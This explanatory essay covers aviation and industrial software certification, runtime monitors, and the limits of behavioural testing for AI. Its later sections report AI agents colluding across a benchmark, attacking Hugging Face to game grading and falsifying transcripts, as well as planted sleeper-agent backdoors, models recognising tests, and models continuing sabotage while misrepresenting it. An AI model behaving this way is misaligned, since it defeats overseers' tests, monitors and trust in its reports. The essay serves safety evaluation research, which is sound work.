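A stick pusher is a device that tips an aircraft's nose down when the wings are about to stall. In a simplified design, two sensors measure the angle at which air meets the wings. The software should activate the pusher only if both sensors show a dangerously high angle and the aircraft is in the air.

Engineers first assess how much harm a failure could cause. An unwanted nose-down push just after take-off could send the aircraft into the ground, so they would classify it as catastrophic. Under *AC 25.1309-1*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a catastrophic failure must have an average probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause one. The classification also determines the software's design assurance level, which runs from A for catastrophic failures to E for those with no effect on safety.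 DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A, 62 for level C and none for level E.

The engineers then write requirements in increasing detail. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes a chain at level A that runs from system requirements through high-level and low-level software requirements to source code. For the stick pusher, a high-level requirement might set how soon the push must follow the two sensor readings, and a low-level one might define the exact comparison to make. Developers must be able to trace every requirement to code and tests, and all code back to a requirement, so code without a requirement counts against them even if it works.

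Testers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised, which engineers call structural coverage. At level C, every statement must run at least once. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Four tests achieve this for the stick pusher:

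| Test | Left sensor high | Right sensor high | In the air | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Push |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No push |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No push |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No push |

Suppose a programmer mistakenly wrote the code so that either sensor could trigger a push. Test 1 and a test in which all three conditions are false would satisfy the level B rule, and the faulty program would pass both. Test 2 exposes the mistake. A decision with 20 conditions has about a million combinations, but the method can need only 21 tests. If some code never runs during the tests, the developer has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code should not be there.

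For 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, someone other than the author must do the checking. The approval covers one version of the program on one kind of computer. When developers change anything, they work out which requirements, code and tests the change could affect, and redo the evidence for those parts. Zietsman describes a similar rule in DO-330, the companion standard for software tools. If a tool stays the same but its environment changes, the developer has to show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. If that rule applied to language models, a provider would have to justify a new serving stack even if the weights had not changed.

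All this work checks the program against its requirements, which may themselves be wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS was following its design when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing's safety assessment had rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic.

### Determinism and timing

Determinism in flight software means that the same inputs and stored values always produce the same output within a known time. The time limit matters because the stick pusher must act before the aircraft stalls. If its software runs 50 times a second, each cycle has 20 milliseconds. Engineers therefore look for the worst-case execution time, the longest that any path through the code could take on the actual computer. They can accept a program that always finishes within 12 milliseconds, but not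 one that averages 5 and occasionally needs 30. To make the worst case calculable, programmers limit how many times each loop can repeat and usually reserve all memory in advance.

Many neural networks can meet the definition of determinism, although EUROCAE's page for its AI working group, *WG-114*, describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other flight software. That description fits a chatbot that picks its words at random. A small image-recognition network with fixed weights does the same number of multiplications for every image, so engineers may find its timing easier to bound than that of a program with many branches. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, includes execution time and memory use among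 the checks on a finished network.

A language model is harder to fit into a time limit because the length of its answer varies. A provider can cap the number of tokens, but the cap may cut the model off before it reaches a conclusion.

### Two scales for industrial safety

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronic systems in industry. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with two numerical ranges. One range limits the probability that equipment will fail each time it is needed, and applies to equipment that has to act no more than once a year, such as a valve that shuts off gas when the pressure rises too high. The other limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour, and applies to equipment that acts more often or runs continuously, such as a machine's speed control.

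| Level | Average probability of failure per demand | Average rate of dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 hours to 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million hours to 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million hours to 1 in 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million hours to 1 in 1 billion hours |

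Writers often confuse the two columns, which makes a requirement look 10,000 times stricter or looser than it is. That factor comes mostly from the number of hours in a year, about 8,760. If a plant needs its valve once a year and the valve fails once in 1,000 demands, it fails on average once every 1,000 years, or about 8.8 million hours. That is close to the SIL 3 limit of one failure in 10 million hours.

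The choice of column also determines whether testing can provide the evidence. By the rule of three, supporting the weakest SIL 3 claim for the valve would take 3,000 realistic demands without a failure. For the speed control, it would take 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years.

Engineers calculate these figures mainly for hardware, whose parts wear out or break at random and have known failure rates. A faulty program instead fails whenever the conditions that trigger its fault arise, so for software, IEC 61508 mainly recommends development techniques for each level. For example, it highly recommends modular design at every level, and mathematical specification and proof at SIL 4. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

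### Do these fields certify behaviour alone?

DO-178C warns that developing software to a given level does not give it a failure rate, so safety engineers can't enter a number for it in their calculations as they would for a pump. Aviation regulators therefore don't approve software by measuring whether it stays below the limit of one failure in a billion hours.

Much of the evidence for level A software comes from people reading the design and checking how the software was made, because tests alone cannot show that it meets the required failure rates. Of the 71 objectives for level A, 29 concern reviews and analysis of the requirements, design, code and integration. Another 28 cover planning, development, version control, quality assurance and dealings with the regulator. Only 14 concern testing, and nine of those check whether the tests themselves were adequate. A count of objectives is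 a crude measure, however, since testing can be one of the most expensive parts of a project.

The precedent therefore supports people who want regulators to demand interpretability. Engineers can read level A software and have a written reason for every part of it. This favours models that people can understand directly, like Rudin's scorecards. It gives little support to explanations produced after a decision, because DO-178C relies on the design itself, not on a second program's explanation of it.

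Aviation practice also gives some support to people who prefer evidence of behaviour. Reviewers read the design and code to show that the software will do what it should, and no one has to explain to passengers why it took a particular action, such as moving the stick pusher. Less review is also required when a failure would do less harm. At level D, for failures with minor effects, DO-178C requires no structural coverage and hardly any review of the detailed design or code. Developers mostly test the program against its high-level requirements, which is close to approving it on behaviour alone.

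It is unclear whether the standards make flying safe. In the NASA paper *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway observe that aviation software has a good safety record but that little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what that would mean. Experienced engineers, cautious designs and backup systems may account for much of that record. A regulator who copied the paperwork without them might not get the same results.

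### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Engineers can write a clear requirement for a network that finds runways in camera images, but they cannot break that requirement down into requirements for each weight. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, states that people can't directly understand the complex design of such a model, and that the detailed design the machine develops does not trace directly to what the system is supposed to do. A developer can show which training run produced a weight but not why the weight should have that value.

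Structural coverage also stops being informative for neural networks. The code that runs a network consists mainly of loops that multiply and add, so a single image may exercise nearly all of it. A tester could reach almost complete coverage with one test without learning how the network will handle the next image.

Mathematical proof can replace some of the missing evidence for small networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program called Reluplex proved ten safety properties of early networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. But the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, the network's basic computing units, and large language models far exceed it.

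### Learning assurance

EASA's response is learning assurance, which adds evidence about the data and the training to the usual evidence about code. In the process Cima and colleagues describe, developers turn the requirements into a specification for the data, then collect and label examples. Before training, they choose how to measure success and which types of network to try. They test the trained network on examples it has not seen, convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, and test it again, because the conversion may change its behaviour. A separate check establishes whether the data met the requirements and whether the developers used them correctly.

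Developers must also state the operating domain. For the runway detector, this might cover paved runways in daylight, with limits on distance and visibility. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system performs safely and reliably within its declared domain, including in abnormal conditions and edge cases. Engineers who can't trace an output to a requirement can at least check whether the input falls within the conditions the evidence covers. Deciding which conditions to include in the domain is harder, because a description that mentions fog but not wet tarmac may leave out the condition that causes the errors. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), EASA had given developers no further guidance on defining these domains.

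Monitoring during use is meant to catch inputs outside the domain. Cima and colleagues consider it essential to check that new inputs resemble those the developers planned for, because test results are otherwise weak evidence of performance. EASA also expects organisations to look for declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after a system enters service.

EASA still asks for explanations as well as behavioural evidence, in amounts that depend on the risk. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, has separate provisions on explanation for development and for operations. Engineers and accident investigators need technical detail, while a pilot needs a small amount of relevant information in time to act on it. In its conference paper, EASA says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context.

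### Current status, and where language models stand

None of this is binding yet. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

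The technical standard is also unfinished. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE are writing it jointly, as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025 they hoped to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE later listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first edition covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It also covers nothing above level C, so developers could not use it for a network whose own failure would require level A or B.

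General-purpose language models do not fit that first issue. Their developers usually train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and the committee has left that technique for a second issue. NPA 2025-07 is less tied to particular techniques. Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway* describes the NPA's requirements as technology-independent. Even if those requirements allow language models, a developer would still need an accepted way to show that a model meets them.

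EASA is updating its concept paper faster. The second issue postponed language models. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning, systems that reason from explicit rules, and advanced automation with little or no human involvement. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary on a personal blog, reports that the third issue also covers language models but strictly limits how critical their role may be. The summary also says that EASA considers artificial general intelligence impossible to certify at present. The concept paper is guidance, however, and the third issue was still a proposal when consultation closed in August.

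Language models may enter aviation more easily as tools on the ground. According to EASA's conference paper, a tool may not need qualification if people or other systems fully and independently verify its outputs. If a language model drafts the stick pusher's code and engineers then put it through every check in DO-178C, they don't need to predict what the model will write.

### Putting a simpler system in charge of the limits

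Engineers can also leave a component unpredictable and verify a simpler system that restrains it. When a monitor detects a dangerous command or situation, it blocks the command or hands control to a fallback, such as a basic autopilot that makes the aircraft stop and hover.

Suppose a language model flies a drone that must stay inside a boundary. If the drone moves at speed v, takes time t to react and can slow down at a rate a, the distance it needs to stop is

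d = vt + v² / (2a)

A drone flying at 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, needs 12 metres to stop: 2 before it starts braking and 10 while braking. A monitor that takes over when the drone is at least 12 metres from the boundary will keep it inside, whatever the language model commands. Engineers can verify the monitor without knowing anything about the model, although they still have to allow for wind, errors in the measured position and possible brake failure.

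*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) reports tests of such an arrangement in simulation and in flights inside netted cages. The safeguards outside the language model's reach held in every trial, but the one that depended on the model did not. A regulator should therefore check that the model cannot switch off, rewrite or bypass its own monitor.

Aviation's guidelines for whole systems, ARP4754, allow developers to hold independent parts of a system to different standards. If a function's failure would be catastrophic, one of two independent components may meet level A and the other a lower level, down to C. The level A component could be a verified monitor, and the other a neural network. This would allow a network developed under ARP6983/ED-324 to contribute to a more critical function than it could perform alone.

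The component's own reliability still matters. If the component makes a dangerous mistake once a week and the monitor misses one mistake in 10,000, a mistake will get through about once in 190 years. If the component makes one every hour, the same monitor will let one through about every 14 months. The monitor would also have to act far more than once a year, so an IEC 61508 assessor would judge it by its failures per hour.

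Christensen and colleagues tested a different kind of safeguard, a Safety Net, on two simplified collision-avoidance systems. Engineers had already calculated a table of the best manoeuvre for every listed combination of positions, speeds and other conditions. For the full systems, the raw table would fill hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can reproduce most of the table in much less space. The researchers ran their network on every entry and saved the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. In use, the system checks the saved corrections first and uses the network only if the situation is not among them.

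The best networks got at least 97% of the entries right, so for a table with a million entries, the system would need to store at most 30,000 corrections. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones, and it gave the right answer for every entry. The researchers could check all of the network's relevant behaviour, so they didn't have to interpret it.

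This guarantee covers only the listed points, and real aircraft will often be somewhere between them. An earlier version of the method checked whole regions, but for a narrower set of encounters. The guarantee also means only that the system agrees with the table, so any mistake in the table will remain. The full collision-avoidance systems are also up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in the study.

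### When nobody can specify the monitor

A Safety Net requires a complete table of correct answers, and the drone's monitor requires a boundary that engineers can define and measure. *Agentic Harness* points out that no formal specification exists for the correct answer to a plain-language request. A program can check that a chatbot's suggested drug dose is below a listed maximum, but to confirm that the drug is right for a patient who has described their symptoms vaguely, it would have to make the diagnosis itself, and would then be as complicated as the system it was supposed to check.

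A monitor also has to detect danger in time to prevent it. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for an hour, but nobody can take back a harmful sentence once a user has read it. A timely warning only helps if the system has a safe fallback. A drone can hover and a chemical plant can often shut down, but an airliner cannot stop in mid-air. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but refusing may do harm if the user is asking how to help someone who has stopped breathing.

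Developers sometimes use a second language model as the monitor. This may catch many errors, but it gives engineers another component they can't verify, and the two models may make the same mistakes. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) proposes combining language models with runtime verification, in which a program checks a system against formal rules while it runs. It warns that subtle flaws could undermine the guarantees if nobody formally validates the language model's contribution. It is safer to have a model draft the rules and engineers approve them before use, so that only the fixed rules operate in service. The paper adds that certification standards would have to accept evidence gathered while a system runs.

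A monitor will cover only part of what many systems do. For an airline's refund agent, fixed rules can confirm that the booking exists, cap the payment and prevent a second refund for the same ticket, but they cannot decide whether a customer's account of a family emergency deserves an exception. The airline could send such requests to an employee, or let the agent decide and rely on evidence of how often it decides wrongly.

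## Behaviour that consistency tests can miss

A system can pass every consistency test and still be unsafe. It may be consistently wrong, it may be used in conditions that the tests left out, or its behaviour may depend on a cue that occurs in real use but not in the tests.

Consistent errors are the easiest of these problems to find. A tester can compare the system's answers with correct ones, as with the payslips in the Australian welfare case, and more comparisons will show how common the errors are. Missing conditions and missing cues are harder to find because more tests of the same kind do not reveal them.

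### Why more of the same tests do not help

Suppose that a share q of real cases has a feature that never appears in the test, such as a new kind of form or an unusual phrase. If the system passes n independent tests, the rule of three limits its failure rate to 3/n, but only for cases without the feature. It could fail on all the others. With 95% confidence, the tester can claim only that

overall failure rate ≤ (1 − q) × 3/n + q

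If the feature occurs in 1% of real cases, 3,000 tests without a failure give a limit of about 1.1%. Three million tests lower the limit only to about 1.0001%. The tester also has to learn how often the feature occurs (q) from another source, since nothing in the test suggests that it exists.

In the worst case, a cue distinguishes all real use from all testing. Then q is 1, and the limit is 100% no matter how many tests the system passes. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test, so the cars would have kept passing however often a regulator repeated it. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

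The legal name for such software is a defeat device. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) applies the term to AI and recommends that evaluators assume some probability that a model is trying to detect the test. A model could do this without anyone having intended it, because training may favour models that conceal bad behaviour, much as predation favours prey with better camouflage.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

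In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports what three outside investigators learned in six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. METR cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited as intended. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for clues about how the benchmark graded answers, so that they could get credit for impossible tasks.

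A repeat-run test compares separate attempts at the same task and relies on those attempts not affecting one another. In this case, they did affect one another. Some agents took steps likely to ruin their own attempt in order to gather information for the others, which an agent working alone would have no reason to do. Rabanser and colleagues' five runs per task can measure how reliably an agent works alone, but not what hundreds of agents will do together. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, an online version of the report.

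In this case, the agents discussed their plans in their chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts, and recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. A monitor that read this reasoning could have raised an alarm, so the case does not show that investigators needed to understand the models' internal workings to discover the problem. But written records have weaknesses too. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only in small trials. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse more than 1,000 very long transcripts, and could not rule out that its analysis was misleading.

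The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had a similar problem that month. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a routine cybersecurity test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters, so they had more freedom than most customers' agents have.

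### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input, called a trigger, switches on. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built language models with backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security weaknesses when the year was 2024. The researchers then gave the models standard safety training, including practice on prompts that provoked bad behaviour. The backdoors remained after this training, especially in the largest models. In some cases the training taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well on more prompts even though the backdoor was still there.

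The study by Hubinger and colleagues shows that a model's good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence that the training has removed a hidden fault. It does not show that ordinary training creates backdoors, because the researchers planted the ones they studied.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Suppose that a dishonest developer replaces a classifier h with an altered version h̃. The developer keeps a secret key, which can turn any input into a slightly different one that makes h̃ give whatever answer the developer wants. For any tester who can only submit inputs, and who has a realistic amount of computing time,

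P(tester finds an input x where h(x) ≠ h̃(x)) ≈ 0

The proof assumes that nobody without the key can forge a digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. If each guess has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of succeeding, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding a difference.

Under this first theorem, someone might still find the backdoor by inspecting the model. A second theorem rules this out for certain simple networks, in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the layer after it. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, even a tester with all the weights and training data could not detect the backdoor in a realistic amount of time.

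Both theorems concern a developer who sets out to deceive. They rule out any general method of testing outputs that could certify that a model from an untrusted developer has no backdoor. They do not show that backdoors arise by accident, that every backdoor is undetectable, or that the second theorem extends to large language models.

### How often models recognise tests

A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, may not need a planted trigger to behave differently in the two. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in four models while testing whether the models would sabotage safety research. Each model played a research assistant at an AI company, while a second model played the user and made up the results of any tools the assistant used.

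The researchers first looked for unprompted mentions of being in a test. A language model searched the assistants' reasoning and answers for these mentions, and people reviewed the passages it flagged. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. Anthropic's 2025 safety report, or system card, for Sonnet 4.5 gave a rate of about 13% on a different set of automated tests, so each rate applies only to the tests in which it was measured.

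These rates also depend on how the tester counts. In this set-up, the second model could rewind a conversation and try another approach if the assistant became suspicious, creating a new branch. If an assistant mentions a test in the first of three branches but not in the other two, the rate is 100% if the tester counts a mention in any branch, 33% if the tester averages the branches, and 0% if the tester counts only the last branch.

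To measure prompted awareness, the researchers showed the models records of both tests and real coding sessions by the institute's staff, and asked which came from a test. When the simulation involved ordinary coding tasks, the best model identified it only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios. UK AISI concludes that its more realistic set-up had removed most cues from the environment, but not those from the task itself.

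Souly and colleagues suggest that cues from the task may be unavoidable, because models seldom face such high-stakes requests in real use. These cues matter less if a real request of the same kind would make the model equally suspicious, because the model might then behave the same way in both settings.

In an earlier round of tests, none of the four models sabotaged the research. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a later round, which covered Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 297 scenarios. Again, none began sabotaging anything on its own. But all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, and the institute could not rule out that this ability had affected their behaviour.

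The institute also started each model partway through a task, with a record of earlier work in which sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never. All four had perfect results on the ordinary test. When Mythos Preview continued after a history that included reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning did not match how it presented the work in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the institute does not know why.

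OpenAI found an even larger gap between tests and real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 produce responses in several settings. The first measure in the table below is how often a separate copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, labelled the conversation as a test. The second is how often the responding model wrote in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it follows its intended goals. The third is how often it reasoned about the oversight process, such as how it would be graded.

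| Setting | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations based on real ones | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing unintended goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, seem to have made many of the tests recognisable. Many of the real conversations that the detector mislabelled as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

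### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one while working on it, and noticing it may not affect what the model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence on both points. In a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues, adding statements about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model took covert actions. Other studies found that models often behave more safely when they mention a test, but this could be because some scenarios both look more artificial and give models less incentive to misbehave. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves.

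A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. To study this, researchers have used a model trained to add type hints, a kind of label in computer code, when it believes it is being tested. If the model adds these labels but its reasoning never mentions a test, it has probably still recognised one. A tester who reads only the reasoning would miss these cases, so the percentages for mentions are likely to understate recognition.

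A model that recognises a test may still behave badly. The agents in the Hugging Face attack knew they were working on a benchmark and responded by trying to cheat. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in real use.

### Tests built from real conversations

One response is to make tests so similar to real use that no cue separates them. Williams and colleagues did this by having new models answer the last message in past ChatGPT conversations, the method described earlier for forecasting failure rates. If δ is the largest difference that any detector could find between real and simulated conversations, in the share it labels as tests, then for any behaviour

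| real rate − simulated rate | ≤ δ

This limit holds because the behaviour can serve as a detector. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests, a gap of 0.26 percentage points. The gap for traditional tests was more than 93 points.

The small gap is encouraging, but a better detector might find a larger one, so 0.26 points is not an upper limit on δ. Even if it were, it would allow a difference of 260 cases per 100,000 responses, which is larger than most of the rates that OpenAI wanted to forecast. The company therefore also had to compare its forecasts with what happened after release. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4, as noted earlier, concerned the use of a browser as a calculator. These are some of the others, per 100,000 responses:

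| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would become about three times as common, which a regulator could not have learned from the previous model's record. It also forecast that made-up facts would fall by half, but they increased. A regulator could use such forecasts to decide what to investigate before release, but should not treat them as proof that a model will stay within a limit.

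The method can also uncover kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to test for. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 responses. A behaviour that occurs in 0.00286% of responses would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The method could easily miss rarer behaviour. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. A secret trigger would not appear unless someone had already used it in the conversations the tester samples.

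Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files, websites and databases. Letting an unreleased model use the live versions could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When that model had no access to outside information, a detector comparing a real session with a simulated one picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. When it had access to the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool results and read-only versions of online services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is promising, but each simulation still starts from what one employee asked one agent to do, so it would not show what hundreds of agents might do if they began to work together.

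### The case for looking inside

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that outward behaviour is unreliable evidence of whether a model is deceptive. Developers do not program a model's behaviour line by line, so training could produce an unintended tendency to deceive. A deceptive model may give testers the same reassuring answers as an honest one. Amodei compares questioning the model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. His long-term aim is something like a brain scan for models that would reveal deception, attempts to gain power and other faults.

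If a cue separates all testing from all real use, no number of ordinary tests can put an upper limit on the failure rate in real use. Examining the model's internals could still help, because the weights that produce the hidden behaviour are present during the test even if the cue is not. In a 2024 follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict when a model was about to misbehave. Its discrimination score was above 0.99 out of 1. However, the researchers knew that these models had backdoors, and a fault that arises during ordinary training might leave a less obvious trace.

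Amodei also describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. According to Anthropic's 2025 paper on the exercise, three of the four teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. The result is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

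In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, Anthropic researchers identified patterns of internal activity linked to recognising a test, suppressed them and ran the tests again. In some of the tests, the model then misbehaved more often. This suggests that recognising the tests had made the original results look better than they should have, which the researchers could not have learned by repeating the tests unchanged. Suppressing the patterns may also have disturbed the model in other ways, so some of the increase could be a side effect.

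### Can interpretability prove that nothing is hidden?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to Amodei in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda agrees that outward behaviour is unreliable evidence, but objects that people who make this argument often don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Current interpretability tools make errors, and a network can store many concepts in overlapping patterns that are hard to separate. An auditor who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and Nanda asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

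One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. Another replied that existing explanations cover small parts of models and account for perhaps 20% to 50% of those parts. Nanda added that many pieces that each make sense might still combine in unexpected ways.

Nanda concludes that developers should use both kinds of evidence, because the two may fail in different cases. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of hidden faults and an internal check misses 30%. If the misses are independent, using both would leave 6% undetected (0.2 × 0.3). But if the internal check misses every fault that the tests miss, 20% would still go undetected. An auditor therefore needs to know what share of faults each method misses and what share both miss.

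Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue more broadly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that nobody can compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to understand without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also point to interpretability's disappointing record. In one study, heatmaps meant to show why a network had classified an image barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the network with random numbers. At Google DeepMind, a leading method for finding concepts inside models did worse than a simple alternative at detecting harmful requests.

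The compression argument is convincing against any claim to have explained a whole model. It is less convincing against a narrow tool such as the sleeper-agent classifier, which only has to detect one kind of behaviour. But such a tool can find only what its makers designed it to find, so a clean result would not show that a model had no other hidden behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour studying broad patterns of internal activity, so they do not reject internal evidence altogether.

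Researchers have since moved towards narrower goals. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a team that no longer aims to understand models completely and instead works on problems where it can measure success on current models. One of its examples is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where a simple way of adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

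The 2026 evidence strengthens the case for internal access but does not answer the objection about proving a negative. The best models can now reliably identify many safety tests, and research on silent recognition shows that their reasoning may not reveal when they do. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators looking for deception therefore need more than a model's inputs and outputs. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US policy institute IAPS, recommends standard terms of access for independent evaluators and asks policymakers to keep models' reasoning readable by people.

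Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. In 2025, Amodei thought it was too early to require internal scans by law, because it was unclear what companies should be required to do. He proposed that governments instead require developers to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

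## What existing laws and regulators require

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, does not require companies to scan a model's internal workings, and neither do the medical, banking and Californian rules discussed below. Some of the duties they do impose concern consistent performance or the control of changes, which bear directly on predictability. Others entitle people to output they can understand, or to reasons for a decision.

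### Consistency and explanation in the EU AI Act

The Act's most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) and some on the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

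Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring predictability. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

The words "in those respects" limit the duty to levels of performance, so a system can meet it without giving the same answer every time. In the earlier example, a model update raised accuracy from 80% to 84% but also turned 60 correct answers into wrong ones. Article 15 has no separate limit on new errors like these. A hiring program that sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects the same application could also keep a steady average accuracy.

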